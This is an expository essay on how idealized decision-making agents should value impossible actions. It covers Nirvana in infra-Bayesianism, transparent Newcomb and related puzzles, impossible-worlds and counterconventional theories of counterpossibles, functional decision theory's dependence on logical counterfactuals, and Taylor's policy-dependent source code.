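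The cosmic-ray case, in which the agent takes the 10 only when a ray has damaged it, shows what can go wrong when the set is too small. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is a single distribution. With probability 0.999 it takes the 5 undamaged, and with probability 0.001 it takes the 10 damaged, which leaves it with 2 after repairs. To evaluate an action, the agent treats the probability of its doing anything else as a contradiction, and gives that part the highest value on its scale. If that value is 20, the results are:

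- Taking the 5: 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 20 = 5.015
- Taking the 10: 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 20 = 19.982

The agent correctly takes the 10, but it does so because the hypothesis made this action unlikely. It would be almost as eager to take an unlikely action that was harmful. Adding a second distribution fixes this. In it, the agent intends to take the 10, and a ray makes it take the 5 one time in a thousand. The worst cases are then 5.015 for the 5 and 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 20 = 10.01 for the 10, both close to the true values. If taking the 10 really caused the damage, the two distributions would be "takes the 5, undamaged" and "takes the 10, damaged". The worst cases would be 5 and 2, and the agent would rightly take the 5.

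### Predictions that nothing tests

Nirvana can rule out a wrong prediction only if the agent gets a chance to contradict it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the million is in the box before it chooses, so its policy must cover both a full box and an empty one. In one variant, the predictor puts the million in the box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full.

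| If the box is empty, take | If the box is full, take | Worst case | What the agent really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| one box | both boxes | 0 | 0 |
| both boxes | one box | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The third policy actually earns a million. But in one environment, the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing a full one, and so leaves the box empty. The agent then takes both boxes and gets 1,000. The predictor was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana. The third and fourth policies therefore tie, and an agent that settles on the fourth gets 1,000.

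The trick does work if the predictor leaves the box empty only when it expects the agent to respond to an empty box by taking both boxes. An agent that sees an empty box can then contradict the prediction by taking only that box. Its worst case is seeing a full box, and then it can take both boxes and get 1,001,000.

Kosoy and Appel call the condition that separates these two problems pseudocausality. *Formalizing Newcombian problems* defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy A such that any policy B is also optimal if A and B act the same way in every situation that can arise when the agent follows B. The first transparent problem fails this test. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees an empty box, and there it does what the third policy would do, yet it gets 1,000 while the third policy gets a million. For pseudocausal problems that the agent faces repeatedly,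 the post states a theorem that the best policies in the model are also best in the real problem, in the limit where the agent cares about distant rounds almost as much as near ones.

Kosoy suggests we could treat pseudocausality as a standard of fairness. A fair problem might penalize an agent for what it will do later, or for what it would have done if a coin had landed differently, but not for what it would do in a case that has no chance of arising. Kosoy isn't sure this standard is good enough, and there is reason to doubt it. Two-boxers have long complained that Newcomb's problem is unfair to them. One-boxers reply that the million is there for anyone who would take one box, and that is also true in the transparent problem.

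Kosoy calls both known repairs "a little hacky". One assigns an infinitesimal probability to cases that never arise, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other adds noise. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, even an agent that it expects to take both boxes has some chance of seeing a full one. Any positive probability of an infinite reward is worth infinity, so a wrong prediction can no longer be the worst case. The agent can also add the noise itself by occasionally doing something other than what it intended, though this makes it perform slightly worse.

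### Why a large finite reward may be too small

In the original Newcomb's problem, any reward above 1,000 for a failed prediction leads the agent to take one box. In the worst case, taking both boxes is worth at most 1,000, while taking one box is worth 1,000,000 or the reward, whichever is lower.

Much larger rewards may be needed when a wrong prediction usually goes untested. Suppose that in the transparent problem the predictor fills the box by mistake one time in a thousand, and that the agent may also decline to play and receive 500,000 for certain. Playing and taking only a full box really earns a million. In the environment with the wrong prediction, however, the agent finds an empty box 999 times in 1,000 and gets 1,000. The rest of the time it finds a full box, takes it alone, and receives the reward R for contradicting the predictor. That environment is worth

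0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × R = 999 + 0.001R

If R is ten million, this comes to 10,999, so the agent declines to play and gives up half a million. R has to exceed 499,001,000 before the agent plays, and it would have to be larger if the predictor made fewer mistakes. Delay also raises the R required. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every round it waits values a reward ten rounds away at less than a thousandth of its size. An infinite reward makes these calculations unnecessary.

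Repeating the problem can make up for a limited reward. In the noisy problem without the option to decline, *Formalizing Newcombian problems* assigns a contradiction zero loss, the same as the best real outcome. After one round, taking only the full box and always taking both are tied. Over many rounds, a predictor that keeps making the same mistake is increasingly likely to be caught. If the box is full by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the chance that 100 wrong predictions all go untested is about 0.37, and for 1,000 it is about 0.00004. With enough rounds, taking only the full box does better than always taking both.

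### Is this evidential reasoning in disguise?

An evidential agent that gives wrong predictions a probability of zero also compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. Nirvana is therefore a roundabout way of doing the same thing in Newcomb's problem, but the two approaches lead to different choices in some other problems.

In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and refusing is worth 0. An evidential agent that has already seen heads refuses, because paying would lose it $100 and refusing would lose it nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays. If the predictor wrongly expected it to refuse, the agent would have an even chance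 of getting heads and contradicting the prediction. Because a failed prediction counts as infinitely good, that environment is worth infinity, and the worst case for paying remains 4,950.

In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays because paying means there are no termites, even though paying has no effect on termites. An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). The infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay, and an owner with that policy loses only $10,000 on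 average.

These differences come mainly from choosing a whole policy in advance. An evidential agent that chose its policy before the coin toss or the letter would also pay the mugger and refuse the blackmailer. Nirvana itself adds a way to value each policy. An evidential agent certain that it will take one box has no defined value for taking both, but an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a probability for its own policy and values each policy using the environment that predicts it.

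However, Nirvana gives two-boxers no reason to change their minds. They think the payoffs in the impossible cells should be the money that would be in the boxes, and with those payoffs an agent following the worst-case rule would also take both. Nirvana makes the one-boxer's reasoning precise only if we have already agreed to disregard failed predictions.

### A working program

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Each member of the agent's set has a probability distribution, a weight λ and a constant b, and it values a reward as

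λ × (the expected reward) + b

When the agent observes something, each member's weight falls according to how improbable the observation was under that member. The update also adds the expected reward from the branches that the observation ruled out to the member's constant. An infra-Bayesian agent that has seen heads in counterfactual mugging can therefore still take account of the $10,000 for tails. The program keeps the calculation manageable by storing only the corners of the set, because no other member can change a minimum. In each round it finds the worst case for every policy on a list, chooses the policy with the best worst case, acts, and updates.

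In the Newcomb test, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor's accuracy, α, ranges from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Always taking one box earns 10α on average, and always taking both earns 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. These averages are equal when α is 0.55. Over 1,000 simulated episodes at each accuracy, the agent made the choice with the higher average payoff, taking both boxes below that threshold and one box above it.

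This result provides no evidence about Nirvana, because the program doesn't use it. The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the program calculates the prediction directly from whichever policy the agent is considering, so the agent never has to value a failed prediction by a perfect predictor. The worst-case rule also matters little here, since averaging the payoffs for each policy would lead to the same choices. Calculating the prediction directly does let the agent consider random policies without expecting an infinite reward. Aryal and colleagues report that the agent also chose optimally in other prediction problems, some of which require randomizing.

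Their other experiments test the worst-case rule itself. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities that may change every round. The probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always plays the second, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent might play either machine, depending on its prior, but it would also choose the second if it considered all the permitted probabilities equally likely.

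In another experiment, one machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less the agent earns than it would expect to earn if it knew which world it was in.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
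|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a correctly informed Bayesian agent when most worlds were risky, and far better than a misinformed one. When most worlds were safe, it still avoided a trap that was rarely there, and its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's.

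## The view that impossible situations have consequences of their own

The chicken rule and Nirvana give impossible situations values that programmers picked for their effect on the agent's choice. These values are not estimates, since nobody thinks a program that contradicted a perfect predictor would really get an infinite reward. Non-vacuists hold that an impossible situation has consequences of its own, which should determine its value. For example, if Agent took the 5, it would get 5 dollars, so the value assigned to taking the 5 should be 5.

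The program that always outputs Low shows why someone might find this view appealing. Assigning the highest or lowest value to the impossible outputs could not identify which output would have been best, but the real payoffs, 3 for High and 2 for Med, rank the outputs correctly. These payoffs are also the same whether a programmer reviews the program or the program reviews itself. Williamson and other vacuists deny that anything could make these payoffs correct rather than a million, so non-vacuists have to explain what makes them correct.

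### Counterpossibles that a science uses

A vacuist can dismiss the sentence about Hobbes and the children as a slip of intuition. Dismissing a branch of mathematics is harder, and Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that vacuists would have to dismiss computability theory. A problem is decidable if some step-by-step procedure always answers it correctly in a finite time, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that logical validity is not decidable. Nor are the halting problem (which programs eventually stop) and arithmetical truth. Jenny's argument rests on the two claims that Dohrn discusses:

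- If validity were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

Computability theorists accept that if an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide the halting problem, but they reject the same claim about arithmetical truth. To judge these claims, they imagine a computer connected to an oracle that correctly answers every question about validity. A program could use those answers to decide which programs halt, but no program could use them to decide which arithmetical statements are true. Theorists therefore say that the halting problem "reduces" to validity and that arithmetical truth does not.

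Yet the "if" part of both claims is impossible. An algorithm is an abstract object, like a number, so if none decides validity, none could have. Vacuism therefore makes both claims true. Textbooks explain "A reduces to B" as "if we could decide B, we could decide A", so under vacuism every problem would reduce to every undecidable one. The field could then study only which problems are decidable. Jenny thinks philosophers should revise their theory of counterfactuals rather than ask mathematicians to accept this result.

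Vacuists can answer that mathematicians don't mean these conditionals literally, and Jenny tests seven versions of that answer. One version treats the claims as material conditionals. But "if validity were decidable, halting would be decidable and arithmetical truth would not" is true, and it becomes false if we replace "validity" with "validity and arithmetical truth". Adding to the "if" part can't make a true material conditional false. Another version replaces the impossible algorithms with imaginary machines that finish infinitely many steps in two minutes, each step taking half as long as the one before. Such machines could solve both problems in certain pairs where neither problem reduces to the other, so this version gives wrong answers about which problems reduce to which.

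The most successful version holds that some algorithm would decide halting for anyone who had complete information about validity, which is possible to have, even if only for a deity. Jenny admits that this analysis gives the right results, but objects that it relies on a concept that mathematicians learn through the counterpossibles. That objection concerns how people come to understand reduction. A vacuist could accept it and reply, as Dohrn does, that the counterpossibles need only seem true or false to help people understand it.

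Jenny also offers a theory of what makes the first claim true and the second false. In this theory, a "world" is a set of problems that count as decidable there, and the set includes every problem that reduces to its members. The actual world contains only the problems that really are decidable. The closest world that adds validity also contains the halting problem, but arithmetical truth is far more complex and appears only in more distant worlds. The mathematics of reduction orders the worlds, so nobody has to judge how similar they are. Explicit contradictions hold in none of them, so conditionals that start from one remain trivially true.

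An agent would like a similar mathematical relation for its own actions, one that determines what else changes when one mathematical fact changes. It can't use Jenny's relation, which only distinguishes among problems that no program can solve. We can find out whether Agent outputs 5 by running it, so this question belongs at the lowest level of the hierarchy, with every other question that a program can answer.

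### Impossible worlds

*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) gives a more general theory, in which every proposition that cannot be true is true in some impossible world. We can then keep Stalnaker and Lewis's test, which looks at the closest worlds where the "if" part holds, but allow those worlds to be impossible. We can treat each impossible world as a set of sentences, so using them doesn't require believing that they are real places.

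Hobbes squares the circle in the "explosion" world, where every sentence is true, but that world is almost as different from ours as possible. In a much closer world, he squares the circle in secret and nearly everything else stays the same, so the sick children don't care. Nolan points out that people make such comparisons all the time. Mathematicians who disagree about the axioms of set theory can each work out what would follow if the other side were right, and none of them concludes that 1 would equal 2.

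This view leaves classical logic unchanged. The rules of inference still concern only possible worlds, and only "if it were so" statements also cover impossible ones. Some logicians would rather weaken the rules until they hold in impossible situations too, but Nolan replies that we can always ask what would happen if one of the remaining rules failed. Impossible worlds as a group therefore obey hardly any rules, which makes it hard to reason about them. The philosopher Daniel Cohen illustrates this with modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A, then B" and A to B. He asks whether a second rule would fail if modus ponens failed and its failure implied the failure of the second rule. We have to use modus ponens to answer yes.

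To limit how much impossible worlds disrupt the logic of counterfactuals, Nolan proposes the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, under which any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) explains that the usual logic then still holds whenever the supposition is possible, because impossible worlds are too far away to affect whether the counterfactual is true.

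In the five-and-ten problem, the theory gives the sensible answer. In some of the worlds where Agent's code outputs 5, Universe still follows its rule of paying 5 for a 5. In others, Universe also breaks that rule and pays a million. The worlds where it follows the rule differ less from the actual world, so the value of taking the 5 is 5.

Newcomb's problem is harder. A program that has proved it takes one box can imagine two impossible worlds in which it takes both. In the first, only its own output changes and it gets 1,001,000, but the same function then gives two outputs for the same input. In the second, the output changes wherever the code runs and the program gets 1,000. The function then gives only one output for that input, but the prediction and the contents of the box have changed. Nolan's condition doesn't rank these worlds because both are impossible. A two-boxer will call the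 first closer and a one-boxer the second, and the theory doesn't settle which is right.

Nolan's condition also conflicts with functional decision theory (FDT), which says an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. "My procedure outputs 'both'" is true in some possible worlds, where I have a different procedure. Under Nolan's condition, those worlds are closer than any impossible world where my actual procedure gives a different output. But FDT, as originally stated, requires the agent to stay certain which function it uses, even while supposing that the function gave another output. Kocurek notes that this assumption violates Nolan's condition, and thinks most agents could drop the assumption and avoid counterpossibles altogether. An agent that keeps it needs another way of ordering the worlds.

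### Changing what the words mean

Kocurek and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* starts from an objection to impossible worlds. The objection is that when we describe an imaginary situation, we use our own words with their usual meanings. If people had used "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for two different planets, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, and only the meanings of the names would have been different. In the same way, if "not" and "and" keep their usual meanings, we can't make sense of a situation where France is a monarchy and is not a monarchy, so anyone who seems to be describing one is using the words with different meanings.

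They answer that such conditionals do change the meanings of words, and that it is normal for conditionals to do so. In 2006, astronomers redefined "planet" to exclude Pluto, which has not cleared other bodies from its orbit. Someone who supports the decision might say, "If Pluto were a planet, Ceres and Eris would be planets too." This is true if it describes a looser use of the word "planet", but false if it describes a Pluto that had cleared its orbit, since Ceres would be unchanged.

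Kocurek and Jerzak evaluate each sentence at a pair consisting of a world and an interpretation of the words. A counterfactual is true if its second part holds at all the closest pairs where its first part holds. Both members of the pair can change at once, as they must in "If Pluto were a planet, astronomers would be overwhelmed by all the planets they had to track." Here we have to imagine a world where people use "planet" more loosely and astronomers struggle as a result. If Pluto merely cleared its orbit, there would be only one more planet, which astronomers could easily track. Changing only how we interpret "planet" isn't enough either, because astronomers are not in fact overwhelmed.

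This approach has many of the benefits of impossible worlds without requiring them. According to Kocurek, the two approaches lead to the same logic for simple sentences built with "not", "and", "or" and "if". But an agent that reinterprets words must decide which ones to reinterpret. Suppose Agent really outputs 10. If "5" meant ten, "Agent outputs 5" would be true, and so would "the payoff is 5". Agent would still get ten dollars, so taking the 5 would look as good as taking the 10. If "Agent" named a different program that outputs 5, the payoff would be five dollars, but Agent would have learned about another program instead of itself. Kocurek accepts that there are vastly many possible interpretations, and that context has to pick out the few reasonable ones.

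### Why functional decision theory needs counterpossibles

Most philosophers who defend non-vacuism do so to make sense of debates about logic, mathematics or metaphysics, but an agent following FDT needs it to choose an action. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and has the agent ask which output would lead to the best outcome. In Kocurek's notation, slightly simplified, FDT differs from its two rivals only in what the agent supposes. Here s is a state of the world, such as what another player does, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state.

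| Theory | Expected utility of action a |
|---|---|
| Evidential | the sum, over all s, of Pr(s given that I do a) × U(a, s) |
| Causal | the sum, over all s, of Pr(s if I were to do a) × U(a, s) |
| Functional | the sum, over all s, of Pr(s if my decision function were to output a) × U(a, s) |

Soares and Fallenstein compare these ways of reasoning in a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. As before, each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

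A causal agent assumes its choice can't affect the copy's. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so both programs defect and each gets 1.

An evidential agent that is unsure what it will do knows that the copy will do the same as it does. Cooperating is therefore worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates. But if the agent is already certain that it will defect, the value of cooperating is 0/0, which is undefined. The version of evidential decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares write down ignores actions with probability zero, so this agent defects because it was certain that it would.

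A functional agent supposes that its decision function outputs "cooperate". Both programs run that function, so both cooperate, and the agent gets 2. If the function outputs "defect", both defect, and the agent gets 1. The agent therefore cooperates. These values don't depend on what the agent expected to do, and they remain defined after it has proved that it will cooperate. FDT therefore values an action by that action's own consequences even when the action is impossible.

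Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that makes the same choice as the agent 80 per cent of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. A functional agent values cooperating at 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so it still cooperates. It would defect if the opponent matched it less than 75 per cent of the time.

Evidential decision theory usually gives the same answer here, so one alternative to the impossible supposition is to repair the 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares object that evidence is the wrong guide in other cases. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking is then evidence of the lesion, and an evidential agent may refuse to smoke even though refusing won't protect it. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't run its decision function. In another of their examples, two calculators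 on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they are computing the same sum, whereas if both are pink, that is a coincidence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the first kind of connection subjunctive dependence, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) use it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* to argue that FDT escapes the counterexamples to both of its rivals.

An agent using FDT has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions the main drawback of FDT compared with causal decision theory. They considered having the agent ask what would happen if it used a different function. But a predictor forecasts the output of the function the agent really uses. For the forecast to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor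 forecasting as if the real function gave the other function's output, so it would again be supposing something impossible.

### Two obstacles to drawing the graph

Yudkowsky and Soares borrow their method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes with a graph. Each node is a fact that could vary, and arrows run from causes to effects. To model an agent taking an action, we cut the arrows that lead into the action, set it to the value we want, and recalculate every node downstream of it. The other nodes keep their values.

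A causal agent's graph of the copy dilemma has one node for its own action and one for the copy's, with no arrow between them. A functional agent adds a node for the output of the shared function, draws arrows from it to both actions, and sets that node's value. Philosophers have also added nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise, and Kocurek's list of theories of counterpossibles includes several examples. The graph avoids explosion because the agent only follows the arrows and deduces nothing from its false supposition. If no arrow leads from its decision function to the sum of 6288 and 1048, that sum stays at 7336.

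This approach works only if the arrows are right. Soares and Fallenstein first describe the difficulty of recognizing that two physical systems run the same program. The other player's code might be written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled, and no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. Even finding all the perfect copies would not be enough, because the opponent that matches the agent 80 per cent of the time needs one arrow from the agent's function and another from a source of randomness.

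The second obstacle is deciding how changing one logical fact changes others. If Agent's output were different, a program that looks up Agent's output and repeats it would change too. It is much less clear what would happen to a program that tends to agree with Agent but never refers to it, or to one that relies on a rough model of Agent. Suppose the other player in the dilemma uses such a model and matches Agent 90 per cent of the time. With an arrow from Agent's function to the model, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Without the arrow, the calculation is the causal one, and defecting is better by 1. Agent's choice therefore depends on whether the arrow is drawn, and there is no rule for deciding that.

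Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives examples of how far such changes might spread. In one, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that doing so would make them miserable. They believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, they would probably not exist. They would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. The arrow to the father's decision is correct by FDT's own standards, because the father ran the same function. A defender of FDT must either accept the recommendation or explain why the agent should leave that arrow out.

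Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for FDT in one problem changes its outputs in other problems. If it does, the agent might choose an action in the first problem because the resulting change in its action would be useful in another.

A critical forum post, also titled *Functional Decision Theory*, argues that causal decision theory avoids this difficulty, even though it too asks a deterministic agent to consider actions it won't take. According to the post, a causal agent holds fixed only which things causally depend on its action, not the starting conditions of the world, so it never has to imagine that those conditions determined one action while it took another. On this view, it is much stranger to ask how other mathematical facts would differ if an algorithm's output were different.

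### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Even if the graph is agreed on, the numbers might not obey the rules of probability. Schwarz argues that an agent must stay certain of elementary arithmetic when it supposes a different output. If it doubted that 0 and 1 are different, it couldn't work out any payoffs. But elementary arithmetic implies that Agent's code outputs 10. If Agent supposes that the code outputs 5, it should therefore give probability 1 to "the code outputs 10" and to "the code outputs 5". The code has only one output, so the probability that it is either 5 or 10 would be 1 + 1 = 2, and no probability can be greater than 1.

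This matters to Yudkowsky and Soares because they want to use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from simpler conditions on preferences and beliefs. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain consistent under a supposition. Schwarz thinks FDT also breaks another condition, that supposing an action makes the agent certain of that action. If we suppose that FDT refuses to pay blackmailers, nobody is likely to blackmail the agent, so the agent probably never refuses anyone.

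Kocurek replies that the conflict comes from confusing two meanings of "not". Intuitionists are logicians who don't accept "A or not A" for every statement A, so an intuitionist might give some sentence of this form a probability below 1. The axioms of probability seem to forbid this. But "not" in the axioms is the theorist's word, and "not" in the intuitionist's beliefs is the intuitionist's. Kocurek writes the two with different symbols and applies the same distinction to an agent that supposes a contradiction. If Agent supposes that it both does and does not output 5, it can have these probabilities:

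| Sentence | Whose "not" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agent outputs 5 | neither | 1 |
| Agent does not output 5 | the agent's | 1 |
| Agent does not output 5 | the theorist's | 0 |

The axioms require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, where "negation" means the theorist's "not". The first and third rows add up to 1, so they meet this requirement. The table is based on pairing each world with an interpretation. The agent spreads its probability over these pairs in the ordinary way, and only the language it uses to describe them is unusual.

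The reply shows that an agent can suppose the impossible and still have consistent probabilities, but not what those probabilities should be. In Schwarz's example, Agent has to give up the inference from its code to "the output is 10" but keep the inference from "the output is 5" to "the payoff is 5". Both are simple inferences about short programs, and an agent that gave up both and expected a million would satisfy the axioms just as well. The reply also doesn't address the blackmail case, which is a problem for Joyce's theorem whatever "not" means.

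### How an agent could learn which counterpossibles hold

Pearl showed how to work out causes from observation and experiment. For example, we can find out whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch and watching the lamp. We can't run this kind of experiment on a function, because we can't change its output for a given input. An agent can watch two calculators agree on many sums and so gain evidence that they compute the same function, but it can't make one of them compute the same sum correctly and get a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out what depends on a function's output is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

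They are encouraged by how well people handle such situations. Mathematicians can reason about a conjecture being false before they know whether it is, and most people can tell when someone is predicting them and take that into account. The comparison with mathematicians is weaker than it seems, because a mathematician who is unsure about a conjecture thinks it might be false, whereas Agent may have proved that it takes the 10. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of uncertainty about logic would help, but conditional probabilities are undefined once Agent is certain that the condition is false.

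Kocurek suggests that there may be no single ordering of worlds or graph of dependencies that suits every case, and that artificial agents might use machine learning to find the ones that earn the most utility in typical situations. This would probably work in the copy dilemma. Programs that draw the arrow to their copy get 2 each and programs that leave it out get 1, so training against copies would favour the arrow. If the trainers instead chose opponents who ignore the agent, training would favour leaving the arrow out.

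High earnings also don't show that a counterpossible is true. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents who always pick the alphabetically first action. Training in that world would produce agents that consider alphabetical order very important. They call this predictor unfair because it rewards agents for how they decide rather than what they do, and they deny that Newcomb's predictor is unfair in this way. Two-boxers disagree, and more training data would not settle the dispute.

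In some cases there clearly is something to learn. A theorem about reduction settles Jenny's pair, and Universe's code settles what the 5 pays. But Soares and Fallenstein doubted that a satisfactory method exists for logical dependence in general. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypothetical situations to notes on scratch paper, which are tools for choosing and need not describe any world. Yet they also say that their formula works given a graph that "accurately describes" how logical facts affect one another, and a graph can't be accurate unless there are facts for it to match. If there are no such facts, the programmer who draws the arrows chooses the value of an impossible action, just as a programmer who installs the chicken rule does.

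## The view that no impossible situation needs to be valued

Some philosophers and forum writers think an agent can choose well without valuing impossible actions. Some reword the supposition so that it is no longer impossible. Others deny that there are facts about untaken actions, or deny that a deliberating agent has beliefs about its own choice. A more practical proposal is to make sure the agent never rules out any action.

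### Supposing a different program

Suppose the decision procedure I actually use, F, takes one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT requires me to consider the case where my procedure takes both boxes. This case is impossible if "my procedure" means F, but possible on Kocurek's contingent reading, where the phrase means whichever procedure I have.

Kocurek argues that the contingent reading still gives the recommendations FDT's supporters want. If you had used a procedure that takes both boxes, a reliable predictor would have noticed and left the opaque box empty. A similar argument applies to Death in Damascus. Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow, and you know he works from a book that already lists where you will be. You can spend a peaceful evening in Damascus or an exhausting one fleeing to Aleppo. Whichever procedure you had, the book would very likely match its output, so you may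 as well stay.

The two readings give the same values, and so bring back the impossible supposition, if the agent meets a condition that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness:

Pr(my procedure is F, if my procedure were to output a) = 1

Pr(my procedure is F, if F were to output a) = 1

FDT as originally stated assumes that the agent stays certain which function it computes. Kocurek suggests that even a person might satisfy this assumption, if they were so convinced of a decision theory that they would follow it whatever it recommended.

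A program that has read its own code does not automatically meet the condition. A program that is certain it computes F can suppose that it computed G, just as people who are certain that it snowed can suppose that it didn't, but this may not be the supposition it needs. Suppose two copies in the prisoner's dilemma both run F and cooperate, and one considers what would have happened if it had run G and defected. If its programmer would then have installed G in both, it would get 1. If the other copy would still have run F, it would get 3. Let q be the probability that both would have changed. Defecting is then worth q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3 = 3 − 2q, and cooperating is worth 2, so the copy cooperates only if q is above 0.5. FDT's supporters want it to cooperate however the two programs came to be the same, which requires a supposition about F itself.

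In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor applies the contingent approach to agents that know their code. A robot reads that its source code is A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations, finds that A returns X, and wonders what would have happened if it had taken Y. Taylor thinks it would have had some other code, B, and would have read "B" when it looked, because taking Y would have meant having a different policy, and one program can't produce two policies. So she thinks the robot is mistaken if it tries to imagine a world where A returns Y, which would be inconsistent.

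Taylor calls this policy-dependent source code. It gives up the usual assumption that what an agent has seen so far depends only on what it has already done. It also assumes a different past, in which the programmers wrote B and something earlier led them to do so. But it makes spurious proofs harmless. A proof that A takes the 5 doesn't affect the value of taking the 10, because an agent that took the 10 would not be running A. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

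A commenter objects that worlds where the agent has different code may be too unlike the real one. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that turning left yields 10 and turning right yields 5. Only an odd program would then turn right, and worlds that contain odd programs may be odd in other ways. If turning right yields 100 in a fraction r of those worlds and 5 in the rest, its expected value is 5 + 95r. If r is above 1/19, this is more than 10, and the agent would turn right and get 5.

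Taylor replies that it would be even stranger to suppose that a program built to maximize its payoff turned right and was still such a program. That is true, but it doesn't help the agent that gets 5. Taylor accepts that the case resembles the one where smoking is evidence of a lesion, and expects the approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory.

An obvious repair is to suppose that the agent runs the program most like A that takes Y, and to leave the rest of the world alone as far as possible. Turning right is then worth 5 again. But this doesn't settle whether a copy of the agent would have had the altered program too, which is the question that q stood for. Taylor admits that the theory is not well worked out, and claims only that it has better prospects than a theory of impossible worlds, which is hindered by logical incoherence. That obstacle seems smaller than Taylor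 suggests, given Kocurek's account of how an agent can keep consistent probabilities under an impossible supposition.

### Doing without facts about untaken actions

Taylor had previously favoured counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it gets, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Taylor uses a standard pair of examples to show which conditionals this view allows. A nonrealist can keep "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did" because it follows from the fact that somebody killed Kennedy. A nonrealist has to give up "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else would have" because it is a claim about how history would have gone, and nonrealists deny that there are such facts.

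On this view, the agent can choose because it does not yet know what it will do. Several actions are still consistent with what it knows, so it can use the material conditional to work out what follows from each and take the one with the highest guaranteed payoff. Proof-based agents choose in much this way. Once the agent knows its choice, every material conditional about the other actions becomes trivially true, but the agent no longer needs them.

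This works only if the agent stays ignorant for long enough, since otherwise it may act on spurious proofs. Taylor thinks nonrealists probably need something like the chicken rule to prevent that. They would then still rely on a rule about impossible actions, even if the agent never has to apply it.

Nonrealism also makes it hard for anyone else to criticize a choice. Suppose an engineer with a faster computer has traced Agent's code and found that Agent takes the 5. For the engineer, "if Agent takes the 10, it gets 10" and "if Agent takes the 10, it gets 0" are both trivially true, so neither is a reason to call taking the 5 a mistake. The same is true for Agent when it looks back on its own choice. Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code partly because of this relativism.

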